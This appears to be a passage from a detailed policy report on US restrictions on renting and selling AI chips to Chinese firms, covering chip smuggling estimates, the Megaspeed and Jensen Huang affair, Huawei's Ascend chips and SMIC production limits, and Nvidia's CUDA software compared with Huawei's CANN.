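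Nvidia had begun to limit these rentals before the government did. On 9 November, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that the company's cloud partners had to get at least 51% of their business from non-Chinese customers. If the quota applies to capacity, a partner with 10,000 H100s could have rented 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, more than six times what the government's rule now allows without a licence.

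### What Chinese companies expect

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that the rule "sets everyone back in China". He said Tencent might need longer to train future versions of Hunyuan, its main AI model. ABC News quotes him as saying that everyone would have less advanced computing power "no matter when you actually started leasing" or building capacity abroad. Lau evidently expected the rule to affect older contracts too, which is consistent with the 90-day deadline for existing services.

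Alibaba was more guarded. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said on 19 November that the company was still assessing the consequences and might scale back its long-term target for expanding its data centres. Alibaba has the money to expand. It increased its capital spending by 60% in the July–September quarter, to 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion), largely because of AI.

Executives have some reason to emphasise an obstacle like this to investors, because it can excuse a late model. But they also have reason to play it down, since bad news about growth can hurt the share price. Neither company has quantified the delay.

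The rule's effects will be hard to identify, as the case of Z.AI, another Chinese model developer, shows. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. It missed that date partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation (training a model on the answers of a more capable one), according to a person familiar with the matter cited by The Business Times. Z.AI then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the same person said the new restrictions could push the release into early 2027 or later. If GLM-5.5 appears in March 2027, the rule will account for at most part of the delay.

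Ho expects Chinese companies to update and release models much more slowly, and thinks the slowdown could worsen over the coming months. He considers Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba the best placed to cope because they invested early in data centres and hardware at home. Start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax are more vulnerable. If they cannot rent chips abroad, they may have to rent from those larger competitors.

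### Moonshot's search for chips

Moonshot AI, the start-up that makes the Kimi models, is one example of this dependence. In July 2026, soon after launching Kimi K3, it was looking for more Blackwell chips to build a much larger successor, K4, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026). The White House has accused the company of training K3 on banned Nvidia chips.

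Moonshot's next reported deal was inside China, where unlicensed access to such chips depends on illegal shipments. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) summarises financing documents that Bloomberg obtained for a rental agreement from August. The documents describe 32 servers with B300 chips in the western city of Qingyang, for which Moonshot was to pay 432 million yuan ($64.8 million). Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with the servers' owner, a Beijing company that describes itself on its website as a drone distributor.

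If the documents are accurate, they show how much more a Chinese developer will pay when it cannot rent abroad. Bloomberg estimated that the price was about 350% above the American rate, so the same servers would have cost around $14 million in the United States. The servers would also have added little capacity. At the usual eight chips per server, Moonshot would have had 256 chips, about a tenth of the cluster that DeepSeek is thought to have used for V4-Pro.

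By early November, Moonshot was looking for AI chips to rent in Europe. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) describes its approaches to neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. American law did not yet restrict such rentals. Moonshot mainly wanted capacity for inference but also asked about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

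Moonshot also had a $150 million deal for access to Blackwell chips at a data centre in Indonesia. The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that Moonshot abandoned the deal in the week that BIS announced the rule. At $7.19 an hour per chip, $150 million would rent about 2,400 B300s for one year or 800 for three. Both would be well above the threshold, and 2,400 would have given Moonshot a cluster about as large as V4-Pro's is estimated to be. A non-American operator in Indonesia would also need a licence to import the chips.

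People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases and expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. K3 came out around July 2026, so K4 would be due around January 2027 at the usual pace, or in the summer of 2027 or later if Moonshot loses that access. Leading companies release several models a year, so an extra six months could leave Moonshot a full generation behind its rivals.

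The forecast assumes a complete loss of access, which the rule does not impose. Moonshot can still rent up to 200 GB300s at a European data centre without a licence, which would cover part of the inference capacity it was seeking. BIS could also license a larger cluster, though the White House's accusation is unlikely to help an application. Moonshot will most likely keep some foreign capacity to serve its customers but have to train K4 on fewer chips or in China.

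### Objections to the rule

One objection is the cost to American sellers. The Institute for Progress projected growth of 1.8 million H100 equivalents for 2027. Supplying all of that with GB300s would take about 720,000 of them, which would cost around $50 billion at $70,000 each. That is roughly an eighth of Nvidia's annual data-centre revenue at its autumn 2026 rate. Nvidia's actual loss should be smaller, because BIS may license some projects and other customers will want many of the chips. Those customers could include the American companies looking at space in Asian data centres.

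The host countries may find it harder to recover. Malaysia and its neighbours have attracted data centres partly by serving Chinese companies, and local cloud providers now need a licence for chips that an American competitor can import without one. The new rule singles out far fewer countries than the AI Diffusion Rule did, but it creates a similar grievance. BIS has also threatened to penalise governments that tolerate evasion, including by restricting their exports to the United States. Malaysia is preparing to alert its data centres about companies on US blacklists, according to The Business Times.

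Enforcement will be difficult because BIS needs to know who is using a chip as well as where it is. Inspectors can count the servers in a building, but the customer may be a new company with no visible link to China, or a reseller with several clients. Users can also change from one day to the next without anyone moving a machine. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raises doubts about the choice of countries, the cost of compliance and the government's capacity to police the rule.

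BIS makes sellers and operators do much of the checking, and they risk losing access to future chips if they fail. This should work best with large cloud companies, which have reputations to protect and need new hardware every year, and will probably work less well with small intermediaries that exist for a single deal. But large training clusters are hard to hide, since thousands of Blackwells need many megawatts of power and usually outside finance. The ByteDance loan shows that lenders react quickly to legal risk.

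BIS argues that leaving remote access open would defeat the purpose of the existing controls, because a model trained in Johor is as useful to China's armed forces as one trained in Shanghai. It lists weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, disinformation and the theft of algorithms as possible uses, and calls the rule a "logical extension" of the limits on selling chips to Chinese companies. The argument is convincing if one accepts those limits, since it was odd to forbid Alibaba's Malaysian subsidiary to buy a cluster while allowing it to rent the same machines from another company there.

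Critics can also object to the procedure. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) explains that BIS issued the rule without first inviting public comments, using powers from a 2018 export control law. Advance notice would have given Chinese companies time to sign contracts and fill data centres, and Reuters had reported on 12 November that they were already scrambling for capacity abroad. Without consultation, however, companies had to comply with 132 pages of new rules three days after they could first read them. Companies can submit comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests focusing on the threshold and the method for adding up linked sites.

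The legal status of older deals is also in dispute. In explaining the rule, BIS makes assertions about earlier data-centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access, and Morrison Foerster calls these assertions "significant but contestable". A provider that rented out chips before November 2026 can point to BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014. But those opinions cover the service and would not protect anyone who lied about where the chips were going or who would own them.

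## Smuggled chips and the Megaspeed affair

Smugglers had probably brought several hundred thousand restricted Nvidia chips into China by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of the country's AI computing power. Researchers can't count these chips directly, so they infer the total from trade records, court cases and black-market listings. Their estimates range from under 300,000 H100 equivalents to well over a million. Huang denied for years that smugglers were getting Nvidia's chips into China, then admitted it in December 2026. Nobody has yet proved that Megaspeed, the customer at the centre of his brief resignation, smuggled any.

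These figures cover chips that physically entered China without the required licence. They leave out the chips that Chinese companies lawfully rented abroad.

### The gap in the trade records

Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, argue that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. They write for SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on the chip industry. Much of their evidence is private, but some comes from customs statistics. The value of servers that China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan records exporting to China.

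Such a gap can arise without any wrongdoing, because China records the country where goods were made and Taiwan records the country it ships them to. Suppose a Taiwanese factory sells a $400,000 server to a Malaysian company, which later sends it to China. Taiwan records an export to Malaysia, China records an import from Taiwan, and both entries are correct. Ordinary servers, which need no licence, fall under the same customs code and can take the same route. The ratio of 75 is also a poor guide to the money involved, since it would be high whenever Taiwan shipped very little directly to China.

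The average price is better evidence. For the trade through Indonesia and Malaysia, Nanos and colleagues divide the value by the number of units and get $350,000 to $450,000. If an ordinary server costs $10,000 and one with eight advanced AI chips costs $450,000, a shipment averaging $400,000 per unit has to consist mostly of AI servers:

(400,000 − 10,000) ÷ (450,000 − 10,000) ≈ 89%

Some of the AI chips in the suspicious trade could be legal, since they can't be identified from the price. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that about 40,000 licensed H200s have entered mainland China. At $30,000 each, they would be worth $1.2 billion and could account for only about a tenth of the suspicious trade, which Nanos and colleagues put at $11 billion or more in 2026 alone.

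Juniewicz's earlier *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found a similar pattern on a smaller scale. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it. Servers with H20s, which were legal until April 2025, would leave the same gap if they travelled through Hong Kong and Malaysian data listed Hong Kong as their destination.

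### How many chips is 1.5 gigawatts?

The answer depends on the kind of chip and on how much power the rest of the data centre uses. An H100 draws 700 watts and a Blackwell-generation B200 about 1,000. A reasonable assumption is that servers, networking and cooling double those figures.

| If every chip were | Power per chip, with overheads | Chips in 1.5 GW | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
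| An H100 | 1.4 kW | 1.1 million | 1.1 million |
| A B200 | 2 kW | 750,000 | 1.9 million |

The last column counts each Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100s because it is roughly that much faster in 8-bit arithmetic. The true mix must lie between the two rows. If the 1.5 gigawatts covers only the power the chips themselves draw, all the totals double.

The public trade data supports only part of this. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, $11 billion buys about 220,000 chips, which would need 0.3 to 0.45 gigawatts. The rest of the estimate, a gigawatt or more, must be based on earlier years and on SemiAnalysis's private sources, which outsiders can't check. Nanos and colleagues believe that re-exports from the United States are the largest source. If so, the new licence requirement for shipments to five countries in Asia and South America addresses a smaller part of the problem than the publicity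 about Malaysia suggests.

### Estimates from court cases and the black market

The most detailed public estimate is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. Epoch AI used two methods to estimate the total at 660,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The first method starts with chips that went missing on their way to legitimate buyers. Epoch AI listed the cases in indictments and press investigations, which total about 282,000 H100 equivalents. It then discounted the weaker allegations and adjusted for undetected smuggling. It assumed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. This method gave a median estimate of 530,000.

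A quarter of 530,000 is roughly 130,000, so Epoch AI in effect accepted less than half of the alleged total. With the same 130,000, a detection rate of 80% would imply a total of about 160,000, and a rate of 10% would imply 1.3 million. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the detection rate, which is very hard to measure. Epoch AI based its figure partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

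The second method is based on sellers in China, where trading in these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gave a median of 700,000. Epoch AI then averaged the simulated results of the two methods to reach its final estimate of 660,000.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had used similar evidence to estimate smuggling in 2024. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips. CNAS found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, and the stock that sellers claimed to hold implied about 100,000 H100s. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable, and several sellers may have been advertising the same chips.

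| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | about 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter | Up to the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100 equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Up to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Nanos and colleagues, converted from gigawatts | Up to late 2026 | – | 1.1–1.9 million H100 equivalents |

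The first two rows give the figures as Epoch AI reports them. The agreement between the CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimates is weaker evidence than the table suggests, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI modelled its second method on CNAS's work. The SemiAnalysis figure is more independent, and it is compatible with Epoch AI's. Epoch AI attributes 480,000 H100 equivalents to 2025 alone, and another year at that rate would bring its total to about 1.1 million.

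Documents that name specific chips show far less. C4ADS's *Covert Compute* (2026) identified 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought over about six months, and 50 shipments worth $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, says its findings almost certainly understate the total. The findings show that restricted chips reach China and that some buyers have ties to the country's defence industry.

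Smuggled chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s would make up about a third of China's AI computing power, and would roughly match what the American developer xAI had at the time. They would be only about 3% of the world's total, so Nvidia's description of smuggling as "a drop in the bucket", quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, is fair when applied to its own sales.

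### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia servers, installed them in South-East Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Between 2023 and November 2025, it reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion. US officials suspect that some of the chips later went to China.

Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request. It found about 86,000 chips but could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia said it had visited eight data centre operators, but Grunewald cites a Bloomberg report that two of them denied having Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Huang has said it "counted every one". Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling.

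The answer also affects the national estimates. Epoch AI published its report before Nvidia's later statement and counted Megaspeed's missing chips as 111,000 H100 equivalents, or 39% of the total across its list of cases. If Nvidia has now found them all, that total falls to about 171,000.

Megaspeed could have broken the rules even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. Since 2023, a company with a Chinese parent has needed a licence to own such chips anywhere, and C4ADS reports that Megaspeed's opaque group of ultimate owners may have ties to China. Grunewald cites press reports that Alibaba lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. Although a loan isn't ownership, investigators would have good reason to ask who controlled the company.

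### Huang's resignation and return

In November 2026, Huang admitted to an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to him. US officials say she had contact with a Chinese spy agency. ABC News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026) reports that she left the company in August 2025 and that Megaspeed is running its own investigation. The Information, citing two people who know her, reported that she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. It is unclear how many of these chips, if any, were Megaspeed's.

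Huang resigned on 12 November. Nvidia's chairman then said that the board "does not intend" to bring him back. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the board reinstated him days later, on 23 November. President Trump had publicly urged the board to take him back. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reported that Trump cited an assurance from the attorney general that officials had no evidence that Huang had broken the law.

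Nvidia said input from senior US officials had convinced the board that his return posed no national security risk. Independent directors are still investigating the affair. The board has also formed a National Security and Export Control Committee made up only of independent directors and is looking for a chief compliance officer. These changes may improve Nvidia's checks on future customers, but they can't show what Megaspeed did with the chips it already had.

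### What Huang told Congress

House lawmakers questioned Jensen Huang in private for nearly 12 hours on 1 December. He denied giving Alice Huang confidential information, according to CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*. But he mostly answered "I do not recall" or "I don't know", according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*.

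Two days later, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this his first public acknowledgement of the problem. Huang also said he learned of the government's Megaspeed investigation in 2024. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to examine some of the chips, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025.

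In May 2025, Huang was still saying that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted to China. He may have believed it, since an investigation is not proof of diversion, but he knew by then that the government had doubts about one of Nvidia's biggest customers in the region.

Huang's main defence, given in his opening statement, was that Nvidia "has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting" them (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). This is a claim about what Nvidia believed, so it could be true even if its customers smuggled chips on a large scale. Huang said the diversion happened further down the supply chain, among companies that were "not my customers". A Justice Department official told Mollman and Feldman that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

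Elizabeth Warren, the Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of repeatedly lying to the public and investors, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). The committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department enforces the controls, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. So far, no public evidence shows that Huang's relationship influenced Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, or that Nvidia knew of any smuggling when it made them.

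### Did DeepSeek use smuggled chips?

In December 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek had built its new model with thousands of smuggled chips. DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment. According to The Straits Times, Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such smuggling and that it "seems far-fetched".

The traces of Blackwell chips in DeepSeek's V4 models make the allegation more plausible, and the estimated size of the larger model's cluster would be consistent with the alleged "thousands". But DeepSeek could have rented those chips abroad, which was legal at the time. Huang's admission weakens Nvidia's general dismissal but doesn't prove anything about DeepSeek.

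### Prosecutions and inspections

The largest criminal case involves Super Micro, an American server maker. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged one of its co-founders with smuggling AI servers to China. They allege that employees sent $2.5 billion of servers to a company in South-East Asia that passed most of them on. Citing press reports, Grunewald identifies the buyer as OBON, a Bangkok firm. He points out that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts, while Thailand's data centres have only a few hundred in total.

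The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of the servers to China, so even in this case the number that arrived could fall anywhere in a wide range. In Singapore, the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in the region, has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation. The evidence is firmer for much smaller quantities. A plea deal in the case of a company called Hao Global covers 1,776 H100s that apparently reached China.

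*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) counts four federal cases since 2025 and notes that BIS has little money compared with the trade it polices. In the Megaspeed audit, for example, the government relied on Nvidia to look for chips that Nvidia had sold. BIS also has to act before the chips reach China, where it cannot seize them and resale is legal.

Other governments can help stop smuggling. Malaysia has required permits for shipments of American AI chips since 2025, and Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports one seizure that October. At $400,000 per server, the shipment would contain about 30 servers. Stopping $11 billion in smuggling a year would take about 900 seizures of that size.

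### Checking where a chip is

Some proposals would use the chips themselves in inspections. In one, a trusted server sends a chip a coded message that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 2 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. A server in Singapore could thus confirm that a chip was in neighbouring Johor. A reply from Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply proves much less, because network congestion can also delay replies.

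Huang told the Senate that Nvidia has deployed its own technology, Fleet Intelligence, to help verify the identity and location of chips beyond its immediate customers. He added that some customers and countries might not accept it. China, where officials already suspect that American chips contain hidden controls, is likely to resist, but the system would be most useful in the countries that chips pass through.

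Location checks would make it much cheaper to monitor a working data centre, and a chip that stopped responding would give inspectors a reason to visit. But they would not have resolved the Megaspeed dispute, because Nvidia says it found the missing chips in warehouses, and a chip that is switched off can't respond. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it, which the November 2026 rule requires data centres to know. C4ADS therefore recommends verifying end users after a sale and treating compliance as a continuing duty for the companies involved.

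## Huawei's chips and the move away from Nvidia's software

Huawei's chips can do much of the work of running finished AI models, but they are a weak substitute for Nvidia's in training the largest ones. The company also makes far too few of them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will supply less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's. Chinese developers are adapting their software to Huawei's chips, but they still choose Nvidia's when they can get them.

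Huawei sells far more AI chips than any other Chinese designer, under the name Ascend. Epoch AI estimates that it shipped 800,000 in 2025. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that Huawei's rival Cambricon shipped 142,000 that year.

### How the chips compare

Huawei's main AI chip in 2025 was the Ascend 910C. Its successor, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor. The 950PR has cheap, slow memory and suits the first stage of inference, when the chip processes the user's prompt. The 950DT has much faster memory for the second stage, when the model writes its reply one token at a time.

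| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950DT | H200 | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | about 12,000 | 8,000 | about 15,800 | 54,000 | 140,000 |
| Memory | 128 GB | 144 GB | 141 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.2 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s | 8.0 TB/s | 22 TB/s |

The B300 is a Blackwell chip, and Rubin is the generation after it. The 950DT performs 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,000 × 4, or 8,000. That is half the H200's TPP and about a seventh of the B300's. At 8 bits, a fairer comparison for training, the B300 is about five times as fast as the 950DT. The gap in memory is smaller. The 950DT has half the B300's capacity and bandwidth, though Epoch AI expects the units that Huawei ships in 2026 to have only 96 GB.

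The 950DT has a lower total processing performance (TPP) than the chip it replaces. Huawei cut the area of its processor silicon by about 40%, probably because smaller pieces are easier to make in China. However, the 950 supports 8-bit floating-point numbers, which DeepSeek uses for training and the 910C can't handle directly.

Energy use is harder to compare. In Cunningham's model, the 950DT uses about as much energy per generated token as Nvidia's GB300, and the 910C uses about three times as much. The estimate for the 950DT may be too low. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), an entry in its database of data centres, forecasts that a new building with about 76,000 950DTs will add 135 megawatts, or 1.8 kilowatts per chip including servers and networking. A GB300 needs roughly 2 kilowatts on the same basis and, according to Cunningham, generates about three times as many tokens as a 950DT.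 Those figures would mean that the 950DT uses nearly three times as much energy per token as the GB300.

### Linking many weaker chips

Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. The CloudMatrix 384 uses optical cables to connect 384 of Huawei's 910C chips across 16 racks so they can work as one machine. Nvidia's equivalent, the NVL72, connects 72 chips in a single rack with copper cables.

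Huawei's CloudMatrix is larger than Nvidia's NVL72 with GB200 chips and has a higher total speed. Fanatical Futurist's *Huawei’s new AI accelerators smash Nvidia but are huge energy hogs* (2025) lists 300,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second for CloudMatrix and 180,000 trillion for the NVL72. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reports that CloudMatrix draws about four times as much power. Each operation therefore takes about 2.3 times as much energy.

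The extra electricity costs little compared with the chips. Cunningham's figures imply that one CloudMatrix draws about 0.55 megawatts. At $56 a megawatt-hour, which Tom's Hardware reports for some Chinese regions in 2025, its electricity costs about $270,000 a year, compared with about $120,000 for Nvidia chips doing the same work. If each Ascend cost $20,000, the price Epoch AI assumes for the 950DT, the extra $150,000 a year would be about 2% of the price of the chips. SemiAnalysis argues that a country with abundant power can sensibly trade efficiency for scale. The higher power use matters more for buildings and grid connections, because a site with a fixed power supply can hold less than half as much computing power if it uses these systems.

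Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, links up to 8,192 chips. At 8-bit precision, that many 950DTs would match about 23 racks of GB300s. However, at this size Huawei can't give every chip a full-speed path to every other chip. It connects 64 chips in each rack, 16 racks in each group of 1,024 chips, and eight groups in the full system. Neighbouring chips communicate quickly, but data for a distant chip passes through several shared links that may be congested.

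How much this hurts depends on the software. A mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek's can spread its experts over many chips, so each chip has less to store and calculate. Most of the resulting messages are tiny, which suits Huawei's network. Other work may need large transfers between distant chips, and Huawei hasn't published measurements of how well its system handles these. A bigger system also has more cables, switches and optical parts that can fail.

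Huawei has also promised a larger system, the Atlas 950 SuperCluster, which would join 64 SuperPoDs for a total of 524,288 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* (2025). Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 950DTs in 2026. At that rate, one SuperCluster would require about 20 months of production.

### Why Huawei cannot make more chips

Huawei designs its chips but depends on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, to make them in growing numbers. Chip factories use light to print circuits onto silicon wafers. Export controls keep the most advanced printing machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, out of China. SMIC therefore has to use older machines and print the finest layers in several passes, which is slower, more expensive and more error-prone. Its best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre,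 compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

Defects then limit how many chips SMIC gets from each wafer. A single flaw can ruin a die, the piece of silicon that holds a processor, and a large die is more likely to contain one. If defects occur at random:

share of good dies = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone die. If 70% of those work, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would. The same defect rate shows why Huawei shrank the 950. Both Ascend chips use two dies, and a standard wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm². Ignoring waste at the edges:

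- 910C, 665 mm² dies: 106 per wafer, of which 18% work, enough for 9 chips
- 950, 400 mm² dies: 176 per wafer, of which 35% work, enough for 31 chips

The 950 would yield more than twice as much TPP per wafer, even though each chip has less. SMIC's true defect rate isn't public, so only the comparison is informative. Huawei also salvages some imperfect parts. Shan and Patel found many variants of the 950 on sale, which pair weaker processors with weaker memory.

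Epoch AI considers high-bandwidth memory (HBM) an even tighter limit. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls took effect around the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. CXMT, the main Chinese memory maker, is only starting to produce HBM in quantity. This shortage probably explains why the 950PR seems to use memory closer to the kind in phones and laptops.

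Epoch AI built its estimate of 2026 output from these sources of memory:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | about 330,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | about 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | about 870,000 |

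In the last column, a 950 counts as half an H100 and a 910C as 0.76. Epoch AI's own total is 880,000, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. The number of chips matches what Huawei expected to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. The split is uncertain, and Epoch AI calls its smuggling figure speculative.

The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November equal about two-thirds of Huawei's output for the year. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that exporting three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028.

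Epoch AI also forecasts that Huawei's output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it had only Chinese HBM. This forecast excludes chips like the 950PR, which need no HBM. Including these chips, Huawei's production using Chinese memory in 2026 is already about 500,000 H100 equivalents, or 2% of Nvidia's. Huawei's published plans for later generations don't rely on chips without HBM, but it could change them if HBM stays scarce.

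More memory alone might not help for long. SMIC is running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the latest chips, according to Benjamin Ho, the Maybank strategist quoted by Kok and colleagues. The 98% figure may cover all of SMIC's factories, including lines that make simpler chips. But Tom's Hardware had earlier reported that one of SMIC's advanced processes was running at more than 93%, which also leaves little spare capacity.

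DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 950DTs for a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to a Bloomberg report cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That is half of Epoch AI's estimate for all of 2026. Citing the same report, Сизов (2026) adds in *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei* that Huawei has other customers to supply and may need more than a year to fill the order.

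### One of China's largest AI data centres

Huawei's campus at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, shows the practical effect of these limits. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its computing power for Epoch AI from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on the roofs and used the amount of heat the units could remove to infer the electrical power of the equipment inside. They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to infer that the campus probably had about 105,000 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

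This comes to 81,000 H100 equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which has the most computing power in the world. The 90% confidence range is 36,000 to 141,000, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, but they may have missed some.

Power explains part of the gap. Horinger's operating buildings supply about 170 megawatts to their computers, while Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives Colossus 2 about 946. The rest comes from the chips:

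| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power for computing | 170 MW | 946 MW | 5.6 |
| H100 equivalents per megawatt | about 480 | about 1,200 | 2.5 |
| H100 equivalents | 81,000 | about 1.1 million | 14 |

If Huawei built a site with as much electrical power as Colossus 2 and filled it with the same chips as Horinger, the site would have about 40% of Colossus 2's computing power. It would need about 630,000 chips, more than two-thirds of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold by March 2026.

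### Proposed limits on chipmaking equipment

The United States may further restrict China's supply of chipmaking tools and memory. It was weighing new curbs on sales of both, according to a late-November Bloomberg caption in Deccan Chronicle. Nanos and colleagues list the MATCH Act, a bill on chipmaking equipment, among upcoming legislation.

Stacking layers of processor silicon is one important way Huawei could improve its chips under existing controls. It plans to use this technique, which it calls LogicFolding, because SMIC can't print much smaller transistors. Huawei is starting with phone chips, which are small and run cool, and doesn't plan to stack layers in an Ascend until 2030. Epoch AI found that China can still import most of the machines that align and join the layers. Besi, a Dutch company that makes some of them, earned 45% of its revenue in China by the end of 2025, up from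 27% in the first half of the year.

Restrictions on these machines would threaten Huawei's plans for the 2030s more than its present output. The United States would also need help from other governments, or have to make wider use of its power to regulate foreign products, because several of the main suppliers are European or Japanese. A ban on parts and repairs for the chip-printing machines SMIC already owns could affect production much sooner.

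### What CUDA does for a developer

A developer with enough Ascend chips still has to make software run well on them. Nvidia's CUDA includes a programming language, a compiler that turns programs into instructions for the chip, and a large collection of ready-made code. Huawei's equivalent is CANN, which it first released in 2018.

| What a developer needs | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| A way to write kernels, the small programs that run on the chip | CUDA C++, PTX | Ascend C |
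| Libraries of common operations | cuBLAS, cuDNN | CANN's operator libraries |
| Communication between chips | NCCL | HCCL |
| Tools for finding errors and delays | Nsight | MindStudio |

Most developers rarely touch these layers. They write in PyTorch, a free framework in which one line of code can multiply two matrices, and PyTorch calls the right library for the chip. A model built from standard operations can move to an Ascend chip with few changes once Huawei's PyTorch extension is installed.

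When standard operations are too slow, the leading laboratories write their own kernels, fitted to the memory and processor cores of a particular chip. DeepSeek even wrote PTX code for V3. Such code doesn't run on an Ascend, so engineers have to redesign it for a different processor, check that the results still agree, and find out why it is slow.

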